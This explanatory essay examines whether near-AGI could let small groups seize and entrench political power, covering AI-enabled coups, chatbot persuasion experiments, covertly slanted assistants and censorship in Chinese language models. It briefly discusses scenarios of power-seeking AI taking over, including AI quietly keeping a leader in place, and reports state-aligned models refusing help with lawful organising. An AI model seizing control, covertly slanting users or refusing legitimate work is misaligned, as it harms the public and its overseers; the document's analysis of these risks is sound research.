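# Near-AGI and political dictatorship: propaganda, entrenched power and the comparison with mutually assured destruction

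## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The argument about near-AGI and dictatorship is that artificial intelligence at or just below human level could let a small group of people manipulate public opinion, take political power and keep it. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it, have discussed versions of the argument since the late 2010s. Some writers compare the situation to mutually assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because each expects the other to destroy it in return. They argue that the two are similar because every power has reason to fear that a rival will get such AI first.

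In full, the argument has six premises:

1. AI lets the people who control it shift or control public opinion.
2. It lets them watch their opponents, and do without the soldiers, police and officials whose cooperation rulers have always needed.
3. A small group could gain control of such AI and use it to take office or to stay there.
4. The result would be very hard to reverse.
5. AI that still falls short of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is enough for all this.
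6. Because every power fears that another will do it, the situation resembles MAD.

The steps from swaying opinion to a lasting regime form a chain, so a weakness in any one of them weakens the whole. A party with superb propaganda but no hold on the army or the courts can still lose the next election. A clique that takes the capital with drones but cannot run a tax office may not last long either. The separate claim that systems short of AGI suffice concerns how soon the danger arrives, and a person can accept everything else while thinking that more capable systems are needed. The comparison with MAD concerns how rivals behave once they believe the other claims.

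### The terms

Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, defines AGI as AI that matches a human expert on basically any cognitive task, leaving out physical work. (Bengio is a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.) An AGI in this sense could plan a coup and draft the decrees, but somebody would still have to supply the robots or people to do the physical work.

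Near-AGI is AI that matches or beats skilled humans at many important tasks but still fails at some that people do routinely. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers or operators intend, whatever that is. A dictatorship is rule by one person or a small group whom courts, legislatures and voters cannot in practice restrain or remove.

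By December 2026 the strongest AI systems fit the description of near-AGI. They work as agents, planning and carrying out long tasks with little supervision, alone or in large teams, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. They have settled several famous open problems in mathematics. In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, cites a British government study in which models were more persuasive than expert canvassers in ordinary chats. These systems are not yet full AGI, because they fall short of a competent employee on some routine professional work. It is still unclear how much political power they give their owners.

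### What counts as concentrated power

Power concentration is the hardest of these terms to define, since money, arms and fame all bring power of some kind. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs start from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his will "despite resistance". They define it as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. The word "including" means that an actor who gets his way because nobody objects also has power. Successful propaganda brings this kind of power, because a public that has changed its mind no longer resists. In what follows, power concentration means a situation in which very few people can get what they want over everyone else's resistance.

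Stead and Hobbs use the label "extreme" only when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use that power to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes entrenched, meaning nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Acquisition can happen through unequal access to the best models. A company or country might build a lead slowly, gain one quickly if AI that improves AI sets off runaway progress, or take one all at once by hacking a system, planting loyalties in it or seizing it by force. Another route is control of hardware, which is already concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing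 capacity. In the last route they describe, a government adds fairly ordinary AI to the security apparatus it already has. This may be the most relevant route for an argument about near-AGI, because it requires no technical lead.

The disempowerment can be political, economic, military or epistemic (affecting what people are able to know and believe). AI safety writers usually call entrenchment "lock-in". Stead and Hobbs point to several things that have historically dislodged rulers and that AI could weaken. Heads of state have depended on generals, spies and senior officials who might turn on them. Ordinary people have been able to withhold their labour or refuse to serve in the army. Rival countries have caught up, leaders have died, and values have drifted.

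Many dictatorships would not meet this bar. A president who uses AI to rig one election and falls ten years later has not entrenched their power. Even a durable tyranny in one middling country would fall short, since Stead and Hobbs have in mind the lasting disempowerment of most people in the world. Hadshar similarly argues in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, so a group that seizes one government may still be far from controlling the future. The dictatorship argument needs only one state, though there is much more reason to worry if that state leads the world in AI.

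*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, raises a different objection. It accepts that surveillance, prediction and persuasion may expand the influence of whoever controls them, but argues that concentrated influence alone does not show that the outcome would be catastrophic or permanent. Anyone who claims more has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. That seems right, so the argument has to show, in its second and fourth premises, that officials, soldiers and voters would lose their ability to restrain a ruler.

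### When the AI obeys

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) compares two scenarios that begin with people building superhuman AI. In the more familiar catastrophe, the AI is misaligned and power-seeking and seizes power for itself, while in the other it seizes power for a small group that controls it. In the paper, an AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power in which AI does work that once needed many human supporters.

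Alignment protects against an AI that turns on its operators, but it does nothing to prevent people from using AI to seize power. It may even help them, because they need an accomplice that reliably does what they ask. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* can therefore assume that operators have their AI more or less under control, which it calls "a tall ask", and still identify many risks. Bengio similarly writes that even if somebody worked out how to control a superintelligence, the political institutions needed to keep people from abusing it would still be missing.

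The two stories are harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post that announced Hadshar's profile, lists two complaints about it: most seizures of power would involve both human and AI ambitions and would be hard to classify at the time, and most of the value of the future is lost either way. The discussion under the coups summary gives an example in which AI systems help a leader to power and are all but certain to end up in control later, but keep him in place for a while because a human leader is useful in foreign affairs. The leader believes he is in charge, but whether he or the AI has taken over is partly a matter of definition.

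The two dangers are also linked in practice, because a person who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI. Most humans oppose the plan, so they cannot be used to check the systems carrying it out. A contributor to the same discussion inferred that a coup attempt would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves.

People disagree about whether a takeover by a person or by AI would be worse. Davidson has argued that one person taking over the world might be worse. A reader who took the opposite view supposed that a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value, while an AI takeover would destroy nearly all of it. If a human takeover also prevented an AI one, the reader argued, anyone who puts the chance of AI takeover above 10 percent should welcome a higher chance of a human one. The reply was that a coup would mostly replace futures in which nobody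 takes over, because if AI systems capable of toppling a government hand power to the plotter, alignment was evidently going well and AI takeover was already unlikely. This reply is the stronger argument where one country has a long lead, but it is weaker where several countries are racing closely, since a coup in one would leave the international race running.

People can also lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states and economies have served human interests because they needed human participation, and that this need disappears as AI replaces people in one function after another. Hadshar's profile includes a fictional scenario that falls between this gradual loss and a coup. The executives of an AI company gain seats on a government council, the company's systems draft the council's proposals and evaluate its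 options, and thousands of small nudges bring every major decision into line with the executives' wishes. By the end, the executives could take over the council outright but don't need to.

### How the idea developed

An early and widely read treatment was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues published in 2018. They sorted threats into digital, physical and political security, and counted automated surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video as political threats. They worried most about authoritarian states, but thought democracies might also lose the ability to hold truthful public debates. None of these threats depended on AGI, and in 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that persuasion tools could do grave political damage before AGI arrived. The best-known statement of the fear that a dictatorship backed by AI might never end comes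 from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes his remark that AI has the potential to create "infinitely stable dictatorships".

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside classed concentration of power as a malicious use of AI, alongside bioterrorism and mass persuasion. They also warned that a government afraid of misuse might restrict AI to a trusted few and surveil everyone else, which could make it easier for a totalitarian regime to become entrenched.

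Bengio took up the same worry that year in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, where an imaginary sceptic objects that fear of extinction could give populist governments an excuse for a "Big Brother society". Bengio agrees that people need to work hard to avoid that outcome. He argues that protecting democracy and reducing extinction risk go together, because an authoritarian government cares first about its own power and lacks the checks that catch bad decisions.

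The FAQ also contains Bengio's most direct discussion of AI short of AGI. He writes that a system can be dangerous without outperforming people at everything. One that masters language but not robotics could form a manipulative emotional bond with people in conversation, then influence or pay them to act for it. Among the first effects he lists is "destabilizing democracy even more than current social media". This supports the premise that near-AGI could do political harm, but it falls well short of the claim that somebody could use near-AGI to found a dictatorship. His later post on arguments against AI safety comes a little closer to that claim. He writes that autocratic governments already use AI and social media to strengthen their propaganda and control dissent, and he sees a risk that AI, "especially AGI", could help autocrats stay in power, extend their dominance and bring about an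 autocratic world government. The autocrats in that passage already hold office, so it bears more on keeping power than on taking it.

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, written for political scientists in the *Journal of Democracy*, Bengio (2023) warned that a few individuals in control of superhuman AI would hold a level of power "never before seen in human history", and that governments could use cameras, monitoring of online speech and AI-driven policing to tighten their hold. He also warned that remedies favoured by his own side, such as licensing rules and limits on open release, might leave the most dangerous systems with a handful of laboratories, whose controllers would then have excessive power. He proposed a network of independent, publicly funded non-profit laboratories spread over several democracies, so that if one country fell the others would have comparable AI.

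*Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (Bengio, 2024), a paper on the Aspen Institute's site, comes closest to the full six-premise argument. Bengio reasons that AI persuasion combined with better planning could destabilise democracies "in favor of a rise in totalitarian regimes". In his account, modern democracy depends on no single person being able to easily defeat a majority who can communicate and coordinate. Whoever controls the first superintelligence might overturn that balance and block everyone else from building one. He expects some people to be strongly tempted to do this and to justify it by fear that adversaries, including political or business opponents, will do it first, in what he calls "a race where everyone could lose".

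That is the fear behind the sixth premise, and it applies between parties and companies inside one country as well as between states. But Bengio's paper treats personalised persuasion campaigns as near, while the power to shut out all rivals arrives only with superintelligence. It therefore supports the fifth premise on influencing opinion, but not on seizing a state. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar likewise concentrate on systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence.

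Bengio uses nuclear history as a model for arms control, not for MAD. In the Aspen paper he cites nuclear treaties to show that states sign such agreements once they can verify compliance. In September, The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reported his view that AI needs guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. The literature's deterrence argument comes from a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. *Will AGI destabilize liberal institutions?*, a post on a personal blog, explicitly likens MAIM to MAD.

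By the end of 2025, concentration of power had become a separate category of AI risk. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) divides catastrophic risk into destructive chaos from weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AI. Reducing the first risk can increase the second, as Bengio's earlier worry about licensing had shown, because keeping AI away from terrorists means giving someone else control of it.

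Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem, and even fewer doing so full time, so the estimates are rough. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) estimates a roughly 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only an AI company's leader add up to about 8 percent, mainly because the company would have to get past a government that could see it coming and stop it. The figures combine gut estimates with a simple model that also relies on gut estimates, and because they assume superintelligence, they do not measure the danger from near-AGI. Hadshar notes that coups have almost never happened in mature democracies and that a slide all the way to dictatorship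 has been rare, which gives some reason for calm. But she worries that this record comes from a world in which anyone seizing power needed a great many people to go along.

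## How far AI can shift political opinion

The argument's first premise is that AI lets the people who control it shift or control public opinion. They could have a chatbot argue with people one at a time, mass-produce written messages, run many fake accounts that pass for ordinary citizens, or slant an assistant that people already use every day. Researchers have studied chatbot conversations most closely and found large effects. Evidence on fake accounts is much more limited, and the main field trial of a slanted assistant found only a very small effect.

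### Arguing with a chatbot

To persuade people with a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, someone gives it a position to defend and some advice on how to defend it. This only works on people who start a conversation with the model. They type their doubts, the model answers within seconds, and after about ten minutes many of them have moved towards the position it was given.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on average. Telling it to offer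 facts and evidence raised that to 10.6.

Personal tailoring, which many people fear most, added less than half a point, even when models knew a person's views and, in some tests, their age and party. Size mattered somewhat more, with a tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model adding about 1.6 points. But two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers took to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because of the extra training OpenAI gave the later one. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would move the person furthest, and sent only that reply. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. A company that keeps better methods to itself could therefore have a real advantage, but its opponents could achieve much of the same effect with a free model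 that runs on a laptop.

The number of checkable claims a model made best predicted how persuasive it was. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The models that made the most claims also made the most mistakes. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue from facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. They estimated that a model combining every effective method would move the average person by 15.9 points and people who initially disagreed by 26.5, and that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

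The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. One model told to invent facts made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, a senior author, gave a simpler explanation for the falsehoods, which is that a bot that has to produce a million facts will eventually run out of good ones. A propagandist who doesn't care about the truth gains little from lying for its own sake, but has no reason to stop making claims when the true ones run out.

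Newer models have since proved more persuasive than professional canvassers and elite debaters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several of these models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with canvassers and 56 debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The canvassers, who had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers, did slightly worse than the debaters. Among people who began opposed to a position, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a human.

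The models won mainly by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The AI's lead over the debaters vanished when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, though by then the debaters had also had eight hours of coaching on how the AI beat them. Participants were also very poor at noticing errors. Their sense that the other side was making things up had almost no correlation with the share of false claims in the conversation.

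Persuading people to support a candidate is harder than persuading them to support a policy, at least in the United States. The main evidence is a *Nature* paper by Hause Lin and colleagues, summarised for Cornell University in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). About two months before the 2024 presidential election, the researchers randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump and measured how their views changed. The Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Smithsonian Magazine puts the smaller shift above two points, and Science News reverses the two groups, but all the accounts describe shifts of a few points.

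The same team found shifts of about ten points among opposition voters in samples of 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the effects again reached double digits in a test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump long before, while few people hold a fixed view on psychedelics. Feeling warmer towards a candidate does not necessarily change a person's vote. Lisa Argyle, a political researcher at Purdue University, told Science News that the bot changes how warmly people feel about the opponent but not how they view their own candidate. By Rand's count, given in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, roughly one in 25 American participants, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, reported a change in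 how they intended to vote.

A movement that wants power needs people to act as well as agree. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The strategies that changed the most minds did not get the most signatures. Packing the conversation with facts changed attitudes effectively but was the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. The new signatures came mostly from people who already sympathised, which suggests that AI may be more useful for mobilising a faction than for converting its opponents. But signing a petition takes little effort, and nobody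 has to risk a job or an arrest.

### Mass-produced messages and fake crowds

Written messages are much easier to deliver than conversations. A campaign gives a model a position and perhaps some facts about each recipient, and the model writes as many emails, posts or leaflets as the campaign wants. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people in which reading AI-written messages changed attitudes, even on polarised subjects such as a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban.

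Studies disagree on how much persuasive effect a campaign loses by sending a message instead of holding a conversation. In the 2025 British experiments, a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message, which implies that the message alone shifted opinion by about seven points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly better than one generic message. The British experiments were very large, so they are probably the better guide on conversation. The two research groups roughly agree that tailoring adds little, which weakens the old fear that a machine could find and exploit each voter's particular weakness.

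Political messages fail mostly because people ignore them. Some campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections tried to avoid this by using AI that replies to voters' texts. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that used this technology to hear from more voters than before, and sometimes to persuade them.

Fake crowds rely on the appearance of spontaneous agreement among ordinary people, rather than on argument. People judge what is normal or popular partly by what others seem to think, so a few hundred fake accounts posing as neighbours with the same grievance might sway them more than one eloquent stranger. To run a fake crowd, an operator needs a stock of accounts, a personality for each, an objective and a steady supply of data on how real users respond.

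Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warned in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that groups of cooperating AI agents could shift political opinion by imitating human social behaviour and adapting as they go. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies their idea to Africa, counts a group of agents as a swarm only if they keep partly stable identities or roles, act on shared information, adjust to feedback and pursue a common aim with some autonomy. This definition excludes ordinary botnets, in which automated accounts repeat a script, and human teams that use AI to write their posts.

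By that definition, swarms are still more of a forecast than a measured threat. Memory, planning and consistent personas all exist, but *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* describes fully autonomous swarms as "not yet proven to be widely deployed". Operators also have to get thousands of accounts past social platforms' identity checks, which Hackenburg and colleagues expect to become stricter as AI improves. The conversation experiments do not show how dangerous a swarm would be, because they pair one persuader with one person and do not test the influence of an apparent majority.

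### A slant in the assistant

The owner of a popular assistant already has an audience. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported the day before the midterms that about half of American adults use AI chatbots. The owner could slightly slant millions of answers by changing the model's training or its system prompt, the standing instructions that users never see. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed at once, but a subtler slant is more worrying because it would be harder to notice.

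*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) describes an early laboratory test. Republicans and Democrats worked with a liberal, conservative or neutral model without knowing which they had, gave opinions on political topics and divided a budget. The biased models influenced their decisions, but the researchers had chosen topics that few participants knew much about, and people without settled opinions are the easiest to persuade.

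Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion outside the laboratory in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other usual features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first kept the normal assistant. The second got a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The third used the normal assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

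One open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread), about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden argument, which moved it by 0.034. If the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted support by 21 percentage points and the hidden argument by one. That one-point estimate is uncertain, with plausible values ranging from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

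Many participants never saw the hidden argument. After five weeks, basic income had come up for only a third of the group, so the researchers added a news digest item and conversation starters about the economy. Four in ten still never encountered the argument. When it did appear, it typically took up 54 words in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 in the open debate. The estimated effect on people who received it was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users whose habits gave the assistant more than twice as many chances to raise the argument were no more persuaded than the rest.

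The model was probably not the reason for the weak effect. In a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant instructed to view it favorably, and their opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations. A slanted assistant can shift opinions when people discuss the subject with it, but they rarely do so while planning trips and writing emails.

Users of the slanted assistant were also slightly more likely to call it biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it any less during the eight weeks. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct people's misconceptions about economics and found it less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

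This is good evidence against the idea that an AI company could quietly turn a country's opinion with one hidden instruction. It is weaker evidence about a determined company or government, because the assistant could bring up basic income at most once in a relevant session, and Velez and colleagues did not train a model specifically to persuade. But they chose an issue on which opinions are easy to move, so the effect would probably have been even smaller in a heated election. The two main limits they identify on such influence are that users can switch to another assistant and that outsiders can test its answers for bias. Both depend on a free market and free researchers, which a ruler who controlled every permitted assistant could take away.

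### Why elections are harder to move than survey answers

Political scientists were sceptical about persuasion long before chatbots. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point. They cite work by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, whose review of 49 field experiments found that campaign contact has minimal persuasive effects in general elections. Kalla also co-wrote the basic income study, whose result fits the older pattern quite well.

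One explanation is that a voter has to receive a message before he can accept it, and most AI experiments guarantee that he receives it by paying people to take part. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In one of their experiments, on immigration, 5,198 Americans each talked with a chatbot, watched a three-minute video of a teacher or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher's video were about equally persuasive. A second experiment, with 5,267 people, found no advantage for the chatbot over real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

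This seems hard to reconcile with an AI that beats world-champion debaters, but the models were older and had been told to build rapport, listen and show compassion, as a good canvasser would. In the 2025 British experiments, a similar canvassing style worked less well than just telling the model to be persuasive. A chatbot that presented many facts might have beaten the advertisements.

Campaigns would still have had to pay to reach people. Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot campaign costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting voters' attention, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Despite this saving, they concluded that traditional methods were still much easier to expand. A campaign can show an advertisement to millions of people who did not ask for it, but it cannot make them talk to a chatbot.

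Some people choose to discuss politics with AI. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) described voters who used chatbots to research their midterm ballots and even to choose candidates, and McQue found chatbots getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. But such conversations are a small part of what people do with AI. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, elections and voting accounted for about 0.51 percent of American conversations with its assistant Claude in the last week of September 2026, and requests for a voting recommendation for about 0.01 percent. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* found that users want information more than recommendations and ask for more of it near elections, which helps a propagandist because the effects of persuasion fade with time.

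| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), British issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, US presidential candidates | 1 month | about a third |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), British issues | 5–10 months | 14% |

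The rows do not form a single curve because the subjects and models differ, but a third to three-fifths of the effect seems to remain after about a month, and much less after most of a year. In the longest follow-up, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a companion test, the AI had raised far more money for charity than professional fundraisers did, but four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. Anyone who wanted to maintain a shift in opinion would therefore have to keep talking to the same people.

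Opponents can try to persuade the same people. In the American experiment the bots shifted opinion in both directions, and two campaigns with similar tools would cancel out much of each other's effect. The advantage might then pass to the companies that make the models. According to the 2026 study of debaters and canvassers, even if every campaign had equal access, a supplier could tilt the contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for. This may matter more to the dictatorship argument than the skill of any single bot, because only a few companies make the best models.

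### A worked example

These figures are illustrative, not a forecast. Suppose 10 million people vote in an election between two candidates, A and B. A's campaign gets 10 percent of them, a million people, to have a proper conversation with its bot. Four percent of those, or 40,000, switch from B to A, in line with Rand's figure of one in 25 for the United States. Half of them still prefer A on election day.

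A has then gained 20,000 votes, which is 0.2 percent of the total. B has lost the same 20,000, so the gap between them moves by 40,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points. In general:

change in margin = 2 × share reached × share who switch × share of the effect that lasts

2 × 0.10 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.004, or 0.4 points

If the bot moves 0.2 percentage points of the vote from candidate B to candidate A, it changes the result only when B would otherwise have won by less than 0.4 points. It would turn a 50.1 to 49.9 percent win for B into a win for A by the same score, but B would still win a race that stood at 51 to 49. Some elections are that close. The American presidential election of 2000 was decided by 537 votes in Florida, out of almost six million.

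The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the conversations took place ten months before the vote and only 14 percent of the effect survived, the margin would move by about 0.1 points. It would also move by about 0.1 points if B's campaign reached 8 percent of voters with an equally good bot. If 10 percent of people switched, as in Canada and Poland, the shift would grow from the original 0.4 points to a full point. The assumption about reach may well be the most generous, because people rarely bring up elections with a chatbot.

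A campaign can succeed on these terms without controlling the population. Of the million people who talked to the bot, 960,000 kept their original choice, and half of the 40,000 who switched had changed back by election day. The winner gets an office with real powers, but whether they could use it to take over the state is a separate question.

The formula also shows that AI propaganda would be far more powerful, even with no improvement in the bot's arguments, if a government could make people listen and silence the opposition. Suppose every voter had to talk with the government's bot just before the election, nobody could hear a reply from the other side, and people switched at the Canadian and Polish rate. Ten percent of voters would change their minds, moving the margin by 20 points, enough to overturn most elections. A government can impose these conditions only if it already has a good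 deal of power over what people read and say.

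## AI in censorship, surveillance and repression

A government can control public opinion without changing anyone's mind. It can restrict what people read, dictate what chatbots tell them, find its critics and stop them from organising. Citizens may despise their rulers but do nothing, because each thinks he is alone or expects to be the only one arrested.

### Why people who agree stay at home

Protesting is dangerous when ten people turn up and much safer when a hundred thousand do, so each person's decision depends on how many others they expect to join them. Under repression people hide what they think, which makes that number very hard to guess. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) uses this reasoning to explain why Chinese censors have often tolerated harsh criticism while deleting posts that could help people act together. Complaints about a corrupt mayor give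 the central government useful information, whereas a post announcing a march shows people angry at the mayor how many others are angry too.

In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's model of crowds, detaining one person can be enough to stop a protest. Suppose 100 people all dislike the government. One will protest alone, one will join after seeing one person in the street, one after seeing two, and so on up to somebody who needs to see 99. The first person goes out, the second follows, and eventually all 100 are there. But if the police detain the second person beforehand, the first protests alone. The others still dislike the government, but each needs to see at least two people in the street before joining.

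Surveillance helps the police find the people who would protest early, and fear of it makes everyone else wait for a larger crowd before joining. Censorship hides the people who are already protesting.

Citizens don't know one another's views, and Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that the ruler doesn't know them either. If he cannot tell radicals from moderates, he has to spend money on everybody, through welfare and other public goods, in the hope that the moderates will stay at home and leave the radicals too few to matter. Once he can identify the radicals through surveillance, he can arrest them instead, which is cheaper.

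Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a digital surveillance system that China's police ministry proposed in 1998 and later introduced county by county. He compared changes in counties that had completed the system with changes in counties that had not. With the system in place, local governments spent more on security, arrested more political activists, and provided less welfare, agricultural investment and other public goods. Much of Golden Shield consisted of databases, identity tracking and ordinary cameras, so this is evidence about digital surveillance in general more than about AI. The findings count against the idea that a ruler who understands his people better will treat them better.

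### Censorship inside language models

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require systems to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites subversion or undermines national unity. Companies must pass a security assessment and register before they offer a service to the public. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

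Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese model BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No model from outside China refused more than 3 percent of the time. The Chinese models also tended to give more answers that were completely wrong. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Users may believe a confident false answer and not realize, as they would after a refusal, that something is being hidden.

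The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, and ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was released before the rules took effect. This points towards government regulation as a cause, though Pan and Xu say that their study cannot prove it. Some of the gap could also come from training data or the companies' own choices.

Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests asking AI models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They changed only the place names and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Four Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests about China, 24 percent of those about the foreign democracy and 28.5 percent of those about the invented place. Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed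 the user to official channels.

The models were also wary of organising as such. Across all three settings, their refusal rates were:

| What the user wanted | In favour of the government | Against the government |
|---|---|---|
| To express an opinion | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| To organise other people | 53.7% | 65.7% |

They refused to help people rally for the government more often than to help them criticise it. The theory of protest predicts this, because a crowd that has learned to assemble for one purpose can assemble for another. American models showed a weaker version of both patterns, refusing 23 percent of requests about China and none about the foreign democracy, so general caution about sensitive subjects probably explains part of the result. The gap in refusals between China and other places also shrank to about 20 percentage points when the researchers wrote in Chinese. This was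 partly because the models more often gave evasive answers instead of refusing outright, but counting evasions as refusals closed only part of the difference.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT also had very high refusal rates when users asked them in Russian about political figures, although a model sometimes "refuses" only because it doesn't recognise the name.

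States can also influence foreign models, because AI companies train on text from the open internet and governments publish a great deal of it for free. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a public training dataset for passages from articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language part and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most readers and AI developers would not have recognised the source.

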